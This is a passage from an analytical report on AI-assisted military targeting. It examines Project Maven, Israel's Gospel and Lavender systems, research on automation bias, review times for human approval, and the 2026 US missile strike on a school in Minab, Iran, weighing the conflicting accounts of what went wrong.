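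Each of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without AI. The relaxed rules covered the last nine months of the "before" period and continued afterwards, which makes their effect hard to separate from that of AI. A fair test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi accepts that this makes firm conclusions nearly impossible.

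The difference in deaths per strike is also so small that one more strike in the earlier period, killing ten people, would have erased it. Maven may also have had little effect during part of the "after" period, because the first algorithms in Somalia worked so badly that operators stopped using them.

Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that nothing in the record supports the claim that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, is sounder. The official record provides little evidence either way. An archived Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, lists between 91 and 167 civilian deaths from American actions there, of which US forces had confirmed five. Later comparisons will be harder because US Africa Command stopped publishing estimates of casualties and civilian harm in 2025, though it reported at least 104 strikes in Somalia in the first 11 months of 2026, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes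 in Somalia This Year* (2026).

### The van at Barisha

A case from Syria shows in more detail how a detection can lead to an attack. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of the American cameras were pointed at the compound. About 300 metres away, a labourer named Barakat was going home from an olive press with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. He later told NPR that they had bought coffee and pumpkin seeds on the way.

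According to Manson's book, Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the van, killing both of Barakat's friends. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

The military said at the time that the van had shown hostile intent, and it rejected Barakat's claim that he and his friends were civilians. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that the Pentagon never released the results.

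If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and the commander misjudged who was in it or whether it was a threat. That judgment had not been automated, and Maven did not remove a spotter here. But the commander could make the mistake only because the software had pointed out the van, a civilian vehicle, to people in the middle of a dangerous raid who had very little time to learn anything else about it.

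### The case that such tools can protect civilians

The people who built Maven argue that its ability to notice things would prevent deaths. After the Kabul strike of August 2021, which killed ten civilians and did not involve Maven, a member of the Maven team wrote that the civilians would have lived if resistance to the project had not delayed AI for drone video.

That is plausible for one of the errors in Kabul, because software that marks every person in a picture might have detected the child the strike team missed. It would have helped much less with the earlier mistake of treating an aid worker's errands as a bomber's route, and it might have made that mistake worse by tracking the car more reliably.

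Another member of the team, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot", because it would have recognised patterns that the people missed. Software does not get tired, and it can compare every target with every known friendly position. But this check depends on someone having entered those positions correctly, which was the problem in several of the short rounds in Vietnam.

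Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could improve the military's record, for example by modelling how a weapon would damage local buildings. She also saw a tension between the speed AI offers and the time needed to study where civilians are. Staff could use the hours Maven saves to examine each target more carefully or to attack more targets, and the exercises rewarded attacking more.

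Houston Cantwell, a retired Air Force general, told the magazine about a decision that would be difficult to automate. In 2010 he was flying one of two F-16s above an Army convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from a town. The rules allowed the pilots to bomb the buildings the shots were coming from. But they saw no vehicles exploding, no soldiers seemed to be dying, and they worried about people in the nearby houses, so they held off. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later. Software could have shown the pilots how many houses were close to the target, but they also had to judge whether the convoy could wait.

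Maven tags every piece of data, so its developers argue that after a mistake, investigators could find out which image an officer saw, when the officer approved the target and how old the intelligence was. An artillery observer's radio call left far less of a record. Manson thinks Maven's records could improve accountability if the military discloses how long its staff spend on each decision and how many sources they check.

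## Human approval when targets come quickly

An officer can approve a strike in Maven after seeing only what is on the screen. Defenders of the software often cite this approval as proof that people are still in control. How much it protects civilians depends on what officers can find out before they approve, which depends partly on how much time they have.

### Approving, observing and verifying

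Approval means someone with authority agrees to an attack. Observation means someone is watching the target. Independent verification means someone has checked the file's description of the target against outside information.

If an arms store has become a clinic, the approving officer reads the old description and looks at a photograph of the roof. A drone operator watching the door might see patients arriving, and an analyst who phones an aid group in the town might learn that the clinic opened last year. One person could do all of this, but an officer can approve the strike even if nobody has watched the door or phoned the aid group. Colonel Klein approved the strike on the fuel tankers at Kunduz without a clear view of the crowd or a second source.

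Software also affects what the approving officer sees. NATO is developing a system called Next Generation Targeting. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters responsible for modernising the alliance's forces, it will reduce 10,000 potential targets to a ranked list of 1,000 and spare commanders the "unfiltered raw data". A commander can reject any target on the list, but if the system has filtered out the only report that a building contains a clinic, the commander won't know to reject it.

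Witnesses raised a similar concern with the US Congress in September 2026, warning that a person's approval may not amount to control over a decision made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### What someone can check in 72 seconds

The US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour gives a rough idea of the time available for each one. In *Kill Chain*, Baker divides the work among the 20 soldiers who ran Maven in the Army's exercises, so each would make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds. If two people had to examine every target, each person would have 36 seconds per target.

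Seventy-two seconds is long enough to compare a photograph with a description, check the date of the image and read a warning about a nearby hospital, but not to send a drone for another look or wait for an aid group to reply. Under the Joint Chiefs' 2016 rules, intelligence agencies had 48 hours to vet an urgent target. Even an artillery observer who adjusts fire with four shells, each in the air for 34 seconds, has more than two minutes to watch the target before all the guns fire.

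The average may be misleading, because dismissing a target also counts as a decision. Suppose the team dismisses 900 of the 1,000 candidates in ten seconds each. Those dismissals take 9,000 of the 72,000 seconds 20 people have in an hour, which leaves ten and a half minutes for each of the other 100. A team could meet the goal and still examine the serious candidates with some care.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, describes that pace as beyond what people could manage alone. This is doubtful, because RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) compares the pace with that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which US forces sustained without Maven, the US military's AI targeting system. The report also mentions nearly 900 strikes in 12 hours,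 which UK Defence Journal says it attributes to decades of accumulated data.

The number of strikes therefore doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing them. Staff may have spent weeks on a target's file years before the war, and an officer may have glanced at it on the day of the strike. Even if only 20 people had reviewed all 1,000 targets from scratch, working nonstop for 24 hours, they could have spent almost 29 minutes of one person's time on each. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many people took part or how long they spent.

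This is a good objection to calculating review time from the strike rate, but it doesn't show that the reviews were adequate. Even a careful study of a building made five years ago is weak evidence of who uses it now. The older the review, the more the attackers depend on whatever someone checks just before the strike.

A RUSI commentary compares the 2026 campaign, Operation Epic Fury, with Midnight Hammer, the US attack on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. It argues that the planners of Midnight Hammer included a point where someone validated the data and exercised real authority, and that Epic Fury's compressed schedule left no such point. The commentary accepts that most combat can't resemble an attack on a few bunkers that analysts have studied for years, but argues that forces should keep such a point at any speed so that investigators can later examine what happened there.

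### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The best-known accounts of very short reviews come from Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023. The left-leaning Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, interviewed intelligence officers about the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants.

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that staff had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. He was comparing quiet periods with a war, so the figures probably overstate what the software contributed. +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory* also reports that Israel attacked between 5,266 and 6,231 targets in the 51-day war of 2014, or 103 to 122 a day, and 15,000 in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, or about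 430 a day.

Intelligence officers told the magazine that in 2014 and 2021 the air force had run out of targets with military value within a few weeks. Slow target production had therefore limited the bombing, although nobody had intended it as a safeguard. The Gospel helped remove that limit. A former officer said someone still looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it. Another, who worked in the military's target-producing division, said superiors judged the staff by how many targets they generated.

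*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) is based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant, by comparing each person's data with that of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Staff chose the score above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets contained 37,000 people, not all of whom were attacked.

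In earlier wars, an officer had to build a case against each person on the target list, which then had only a few dozen names. The military called this process "incrimination". The officer cross-checked the evidence that the man was a senior militant and found out where he lived and when he was at home. According to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, officers told The Guardian that several people used to discuss each target and that a legal adviser had to sign off.

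About two weeks into the 2023 war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and judged that 90% were members of the armed groups. The military then approved Lavender for general use. After that, officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind a name, according to Abraham's sources. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that rate, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

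This check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not the other errors the officers described, such as marking male police officers and civil defence workers, or men who shared a militant's name or used a militant's old phone. If 10% of the full list was wrong, Lavender had mistakenly marked 3,700 people, and every man among them would have passed the check.

The sample's 90% figure may also have been too high for some people on the list. A senior officer told Abraham that his unit attacked people with lower scores when it ran short of targets. As with Maven's detections, lowering the threshold usually produces more mistakes.

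Incrimination and the 20-second look both required an officer's approval. Incrimination was a fail-safe check on identity, because the attack could not go ahead until an officer had put together the evidence. The 20-second look was closer to a veto check, because the software's answer stood unless the officer noticed a reason to reject it.

Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted staff when a marked man had entered his family's home. Abraham's sources said that the air force sometimes bombed a house after the man had left, because nobody had checked whether he was still there at the time of the strike.

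### Looser limits on civilian deaths

Commanders also raised the number of civilian deaths they would allow in a strike, a decision separate from how the software chose targets. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the military allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, when previously it had allowed none. On several occasions it accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in a strike on a senior commander.

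Officers told +972 Magazine that orders could cover whole groups of targets. Under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", staff could attack any target whose file listed five or fewer predicted civilian deaths. One security official said that in the past, commanders did not always approve an attack on a house with that rating if no senior militant lived there.

Suppose the military carries out 100 strikes on houses. Each strike kills the person marked as a target and five civilian bystanders, and ten of the people marked are civilians. The strikes kill 510 civilians in total. Perfect identification would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 60 of them. The other 450 would still die, because commanders had accepted that bystanders would die in the strikes on the 90 militants.

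The software and the looser limits probably increased each other's effect. Commanders who are allowed to bomb the homes of junior militants will order few strikes if they don't know where the militants live, and a list of 37,000 names is less dangerous if commanders refuse to attack most of the houses.

The military also relaxed a check that depended on observation. One of the magazine's sources said that before destroying a high-rise in earlier campaigns, staff telephoned the residents, fired warning missiles and watched drone video to make sure people were leaving, which took two or three hours. The magazine found at least two residential towers that the air force destroyed without warning in the first weeks of the 2023 war. The military told the magazine that it gave individual warnings when circumstances allowed and had held more than 25,000 live conversations with people in Gaza. If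 these accounts are right, commanders decided to do without the people watching the video, and nothing in them suggests that software took over the job.

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of this account. In its written response to The Guardian, the IDF says it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It says it assesses expected civilian harm separately for every target and has no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. A military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, said an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve each target, according to SpaceWar.

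The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of an Israeli military data science centre. He described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranked the results and applied a threshold. He also said people made the final decisions.

How carefully those people worked is harder to establish. The military's reply describes its rules, and the officers describe what they and their colleagues did, so both could be accurate. Fortune (2024) notes that the officers are anonymous and their accounts unverified. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) considers whether lawyers and senior officers reviewed the targets later. If they did, the 20 seconds would describe only one step, though a later reviewer who relied on the same score might have been no more likely to notice a mistaken name.

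The 20-second figure comes from one officer. The broader claim that the military wanted targets quickly is better supported, because several officers described the pressure and the military advertised the Gospel's speed. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* reaches a similar judgement, but adds that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems.

### Experiments on automation bias

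The senior officer who described lowering the threshold also defended Lavender, saying he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Anger and grief can distort judgement, but if the system is wrong about someone, the reviewer has to be willing to disagree with it.

Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and colleagues tested whether people trust AI too much when deciding whether to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw a rapid series of images with symbols marking enemies and civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol, decided whether it showed an enemy or civilians, and chose whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer. The robot disagreed at random, but participants reversed their decisions in most of those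 cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

A second opinion that contains no information can do harm. Suppose someone is right 70 times in 100, and the robot contradicts every answer. If the person gives in 60% of the time, 42 right answers become wrong and 18 wrong answers become right. That leaves 46 right answers, fewer than the 50 expected from tossing a coin.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that a short introduction to a targeting system might make users trust it too much, whereas thorough training could help.

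The participants in these experiments were not trained targeting staff, and no lives depended on their answers. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps switched off Maven's algorithms when they saw accuracy fall, so trained users do sometimes reject the software's output. But they were reacting to errors they could see, such as a truck labelled as a tank. An out-of-date description of a building looks the same on the screen as a correct one. Nobody appears to have published a direct test for Maven, which would put known mistakes of this kind among real targets and count how many the staff caught.

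### Delay as a check

Baker argues that the slowness of the older process was a safeguard. While staff moved a target between systems, discussed it in meetings and waited for replies, someone had time to notice that it did not fit its description. Reformers saw the slowness only as delay and removed it. Baker compares this slowness with the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea of friction, the errors and contradictions that upset every plan in war. In Baker's view, commanders learn judgement by working through friction, and friction remains even when they no longer have time to notice it.

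He also cites the US Air Force's 1998 targeting guide, which described good analysis as reasoned thought and "not a checklist". By contrast, a member of Israel's target-producing division told +972 Magazine that the staff worked from a checklist and had no time to examine a target in depth.

Baker's best evidence comes from John Fyfe, an American lieutenant colonel who studied the air operations centre that ran the bombing of Iraq in 2003. Fyfe had served there as a senior duty officer. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003), written during the war, reports that the centre's team for urgent targets had to estimate the danger to civilians before each strike and look for ways to reduce it.

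British officers led some of the shifts. Fyfe found that they reconsidered risks and benefits before approving an attack, while American leaders pressed ahead. He credited the British with "a very positive dampening effect" on the pace. Their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage.

This evidence for caution is encouraging, but it comes from one headquarters in one short campaign. Baker does not say how many incidents happened on the other shifts or what share of shifts the British led. If they led half the shifts and the whole campaign had two serious incidents, there would be a 25% chance of both falling on American shifts by luck. With six incidents, the chance of all six doing so would be less than 2%. The British may also have handled different targets, and Fyfe was describing colleagues he had worked with.

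Even if the British shifts were safer, the extra time may not have been the reason. British officers worked under stricter rules of engagement and had to show how each target served the campaign's strategy and met legal requirements. They also came from a different air force, which may have made them more willing to question American assumptions. By one senior British officer's account, their national commander had as much delegated authority over civilian harm as the US defense secretary, so their caution did not come only from having to ask permission at home. Fyfe's study supports giving cautious people the power to slow an attack more strongly than it supports Baker's conclusion that delay caught the mistakes.

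Delay alone can achieve little. The strikes in Uruzgan and Kabul went ahead after hours of watching. Delay helps when someone uses the time to look for evidence that the target is wrong, or when it allows someone with better information to object.

Faster communication can also help an objection arrive in time. It could have saved lives in Kabul, where the CIA's warning came too late, and at the hospital in Kunduz, where the gunship kept firing after Médecins Sans Frontières had reached an American officer.

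### The commanders' reply

US commanders reply that a person still makes the final decision, and that software gives people more time for judgement. Admiral Cooper says AI tools sift data so that leaders can decide better as well as faster. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw Project Maven in its early years, said analysts were spending 80% of their time on mundane tasks. NATO Allied Command Transformation says its own system will likewise support commanders and reduce the burden on their staff.

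An analyst who no longer has to copy coordinates from one screen to another could use the time to check the target area for a school. Whether this happens depends on how many analysts the military keeps and how many targets it gives them.

The Army's figures give some reason for doubt. Colonel Cukor estimated that analysts spent only 3% of their time on analysis. If that was true of all 2,000 people in the 2003 targeting cell, their analysis amounted to the full-time work of 60 people. A team of 20 could do only a third as much, even if Maven eliminated the time spent collecting data. The comparison is rough because Cukor was talking about intelligence analysts and the cell included people with other jobs. But it shows that if the military cuts staff by more than the software saves, there can be less time to judge each target, even when the software frees most of each person's time.

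Hart (2025), a retired British air vice-marshal, argues in *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* that a war with an equally strong enemy would overwhelm NATO's present methods. Hart wants an AI-driven system that can support hundreds of strikes a day, commanders who delegate authority in advance, and more training for leaders and lawyers. A slow process can also get people killed if an enemy launcher fires again while staff are still reviewing whether to strike it.

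RUSI's report on European targeting likewise suggests that senior officials and ministers will have to become more comfortable with delegation, or set more precise limits on what their subordinates may attack. Delegation could give the decision to someone closer to the target, who may be able to see it, or to a junior officer who has the same screen as everyone else and no longer has to persuade a superior.

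## The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The strike came on the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, when Central Command's staff were working fast. But the school was a fixed building on a site that US databases had listed for years. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) draws on interviews with former military leaders, who thought planners would have treated the compound around the school as a deliberate target. Any of the checks for such targets could therefore have caught the mistake.

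The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Most of the evidence comes from satellite images and from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. The officials' accounts conflict on several points.

### How part of a naval base became a school

The school building was once part of a base used by the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The New York Times (2026) used satellite images to find that the Iranians had fenced it off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016.

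The changes were visible from above. Watchtowers near the building disappeared and three public entrances opened. A sports field and other play areas were painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Google Earth shows a play area as early as 2017.

The school remained close to the base. Human Rights Watch (2026) places it on the inner edge of the Guard's compound. According to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, it was one of more than 30 schools with the same name for families with ties to the Guard or other state institutions, though other local children also attended it.

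In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the building had become a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the analyst recorded this in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, the Modernized Integrated Database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

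The official entry therefore still described a military site. The New York Times reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency passed the building to US Central Command coded as a military target, and that officers there then created the coordinates for the strike. Accounts differ on what the officers thought the building was. One person told The Washington Post that staff had identified it as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area, but did not know whether anyone had mistaken the school for it.

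Each site in the database has an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Post that this site was probably the responsibility of either the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) or Central Command's intelligence staff. Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

### The morning of the attack

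February 28 was a Saturday, a school day in Iran, and the sky over Minab was clear. After bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, the school's staff called parents to ask them to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that all schools were closing.

The provincial governor said the strike happened at around 10:45. Abdollah Karyanipak, a father of two pupils, told The Washington Post that he had arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the front door when the first missile hit. He heard two more blasts within about ten seconds. Both of his sons died. A media organisation with government ties sat in on the interview. Nobody has explained why the two times differ by more than half an hour.

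The number of missiles is also uncertain. Bloomberg reported that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. The Associated Press could not verify how many hit the school itself, but found that the attack had hit at least five buildings in the compound.

The missiles seem to have hit the building they were aimed at. A UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the US had aimed at the school and had not hit it by accident while attacking the base (Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). This is compatible with the American finding that officers believed the building was military. More accurate missiles would not have prevented the strike, just as they would not have prevented the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

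### How many people died

| Who reported the figure | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 pupils and an unborn child |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |
| Iranian officials, in March | At least 175 | Most of them |
| Iranian state media, according to CNN | 182 | 168 |

Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the prosecutor's final count, which also includes 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician. Airwars reached its lower figure by establishing the names of 157 victims, of whom 123 were children, all aged 13 or under, and 34 were adults. It estimates that 95 to 111 people were injured.

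The highest figure is doubtful because news outlets report the state media toll differently. CNN says state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, while the Associated Press says state media gave 168 as the total for everyone killed. The prosecutor's count and the Airwars list come from different kinds of sources and nearly agree, so a figure slightly above 155 is better supported than one of 175 or more.

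### What happened to each check

| Check | Status at Minab |
|---|---|
| Database upkeep | Present, but failed |
| Warnings about old intelligence | Present, but reportedly overridden |
| Vetting | Unknown |
| Current imagery | Available, but apparently not used |
| No-strike list | Present, but evidently without the school |
| Civilian harm staff | Absent |
| Last review | Unknown |
| Someone watching the building | Unknown, with no report of anyone |

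Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody updated its database entry, according to The Decoder. A US official told the Associated Press that the analyst's discovery had not spread widely enough among intelligence and military staffs, and that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school. The analyst had done the observer's job by correctly identifying the building. But the analyst's note could only block a strike, and it was in a system that the people choosing targets did not use.

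Databases used by Central Command carried warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved strikes, including the one on the school. Two of CNN's sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Under the Joint Chiefs' rules, a target should come off the list when its intelligence passes the command's age limit, so if CNN's sources are right, commanders treated what should have been a fail-safe check as optional.

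Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked the intelligence agencies to vet this one, a step the Joint Chiefs made optional in 2018. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Three people familiar with the process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been vetted again. Even in a full vetting vote, the agencies might have missed the school if they had all relied on the same database entry.

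The Decoder cites a New York Times report that staff used seven-year-old imagery. Intelligence officers should use newer images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency when the Defense Intelligence Agency's data is old, and the rules for damage estimates call for images from the last 90 days. The age of the imagery is only part of the explanation. The images would date from about 2019, when the painted walls and play areas had been there for at least a year, so the building probably already looked like a school. Whoever handled the images may have checked the building's position without checking what it was used for.

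No published account says outright that the school was missing from the no-strike list. But military experts told Albergotti that staff would have taken the building off the target list if they had identified it as a school. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that people there knew the no-strike list was out of date, and that cuts to the centre stopped its work on updating it. The wrong code in the database could also have kept the school off the no-strike list.

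No civilian harm official reviewed the site before the strike, according to Bloomberg. By then, staff cuts had left Central Command with only one such official.

Albergotti reports that people normally review the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they send the images for computer-vision analysis, which compares old and new pictures for small changes. The military experts he consulted didn't know whether anyone had requested this analysis for the Minab strike. The analysis depends on a person becoming suspicious first, and the wrong description gave reviewers little reason to be.

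A satellite photographed the compound about 15 minutes before the time the governor gave for the strike, and the image shows that the school was visible from above. Nothing published so far indicates that anyone on the American side looked at that image, or at any other live or recent view of the compound, before the missiles arrived.

### The military investigation

Some people at the Pentagon knew within hours that the US was responsible, according to officials involved in the inquiry. Within a week, analysts finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which also pointed to an American strike. On March 11, The New York Times published the preliminary finding that Central Command had made a targeting mistake with outdated data. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) quotes a government official who called it "colossal negligence".

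The Pentagon gave the full investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted findings in April. Central Command has held the findings since then. Its commander, Admiral Cooper, acknowledged on May 19 that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). He called the investigation complex and promised to publish the findings when it was finished.

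In July CNN reported that the military had never ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which Defense Intelligence Agency analysts review all the imagery and other intelligence on a strike. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable attack. A US official replied that the outside investigation had replaced that stage, and that the delay came from the need to examine failures going back years.

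The sources also said that only a handful of officers could read what the people involved in the strike had told investigators. This restriction is a problem for accountability and also a practical one, because commanders were still attacking Iran and could have used the information to avoid repeating the mistake. Within a month of the 2021 Kabul strike, the Pentagon had accepted responsibility and described its operations.

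President Trump at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. In the summer he said that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but he doubted that any report could be conclusive.

In September Bloomberg published the most detailed account of the investigation, citing officials who had taken part in it. They attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from the partisan newsletter Erfan Media, summarises the account at length, but its headline makes AI sound like the only cause. In October Bloomberg reported that the investigation had been almost complete for months, and that Defense Secretary Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest. There was no sign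 of its release by the end of October.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. That conclusion depends on what the law required the attackers to check. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

### What staff expected of Maven

Bloomberg reported that some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the files on possible targets, but no warning came. A report by Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), relays the same account. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

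If both accounts are accurate, each side thought the other was checking the files. Staff took the absence of a warning to mean that a target's file was sound, but Maven apparently had no function for giving that warning. This is an unusual form of automation bias, because the staff relied on the lack of an alert rather than on information the software produced. It also resembles the problem in Belgrade, where reviewers assumed that someone earlier in the process had verified the building.

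After the strike, according to Erfan, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". This suggests that such functions were feasible and that nobody had considered them urgent before the school was hit. It doesn't prove that Palantir was at fault, since nobody has shown that the Pentagon had asked for them earlier.

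It is unclear whether Maven had any part in choosing the school. The Washington Post reports that the system suggested targets for the campaign, issued coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. But The New York Times reports that Central Command officers created the coordinates for this strike from Defense Intelligence Agency data, and a former senior defence official told the Post that they would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. Maven may therefore have only displayed and ranked an old entry. However, planners also added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and the Post could not establish whether the school was among them. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part.

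### Old files, trust in software, and haste

The evidence points most strongly to human error in old files. The wrong description existed years before Central Command used Maven against Iran, several reviews had failed to correct it, and an analyst had recorded the correct information where target staff would not find it. Officials told The New York Times in March that investigators had considered AI models and other data software, and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

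This is consistent with Bloomberg's report, because the two concern different stages. People created the error and left it in the database, and others later relied on software to find it. But the claim that staff relied on software comes from unnamed officials describing a report that nobody outside the government has seen, and the word "some" does not show how many staff did so. There is also no way to know whether those staff would have searched the files themselves without Maven, or would have had time to.

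Staff cuts cannot explain why the entry was wrong in 2019 or stayed wrong after the Pentagon created its civilian harm programme in 2022, but they might explain why nobody found the error in the last year before the war. Bryant's centre had been updating no-strike lists, but we can only guess whether it would have reached a small town like Minab in time. The shortage of skilled people also began before the cuts. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

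The evidence for haste is more direct. The order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, and Bloomberg reported that staff had far less time to finalize targets than in past conflicts. If CNN's sources are right, the warnings about old intelligence did appear, and commanders chose to go ahead. This is the only reported failure in which someone received a relevant warning before the strike and decided not to act on it. However, the warnings covered possible targets in Iran generally, and CNN does not report that anyone saw one naming the school.

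The three explanations are compatible, but they are not equally strong. Correcting one line in a database would have prevented the strike, whatever software the staff used and however quickly they worked. Even with that line uncorrected, heeding the warnings would probably have prevented it. The case against Maven is weaker. The software might have caught the error if someone had set it up to check for errors, but so far there is no good evidence that it introduced the error.

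### Whether better software would have found the school

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. Software can compare thousands of satellite images to look for new walls without fatigue. An internet search could also have found the school, which Reuters located in Iranian business listings. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts favour automatically comparing the target database with public services such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch.

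This is a strong argument for a tool that compares records automatically. It was public information that the building was a school, the building did not move, and the task was to compare two records. People are bad at doing this for thousands of sites, but a computer can repeat the whole comparison every night. Linking the 2019 analyst's tool to the official database would not have required AI.

But the military already had some of the technology. Reviewers could ask for computer-vision analysis, though they did so only after noticing an anomaly. Nobody has reported whether Central Command ran Palantir's search for schools and hospitals near this compound. The databases already carried warnings about old intelligence, and a new alert might not have saved anyone if commanders could dismiss it as easily.

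Targeting software can also assign high confidence to wrong answers. Military Times describes an experimental US Air Force targeting program that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021 but rated its confidence at 90%. A general blamed the data used to train it. A program trained to recognize naval bases from files that included the Minab school could have classified the school as part of the base.

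### What an observer or a fail-safe rule could have done

No ground observer could realistically have directed this strike. Minab is about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz, in Iran, where the US had no front line, and navies do not normally use spotters for cruise missiles aimed at fixed sites on land. Attacks of this kind relied on target files rather than spotters long before Maven, so automation did not remove a human spotter from the attack on the school.

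A drone operator might have done the spotting instead, and in clear weather could have seen the painted sports field and probably people gathering to collect the children. But drones would have been vulnerable to Iranian air defences on the first morning of the war, and US forces could hardly have kept one over each of 1,000 targets. An observer would also have needed a way to stop the missile. A Tomahawk flies at a little under 900 kilometres an hour, so one launched from 600 kilometres away takes about 40 minutes to arrive. Recent versions can receive a new target by satellite link during the flight, so a late objection has some chance of diverting the missile if somebody is watching and has the authority to redirect it.

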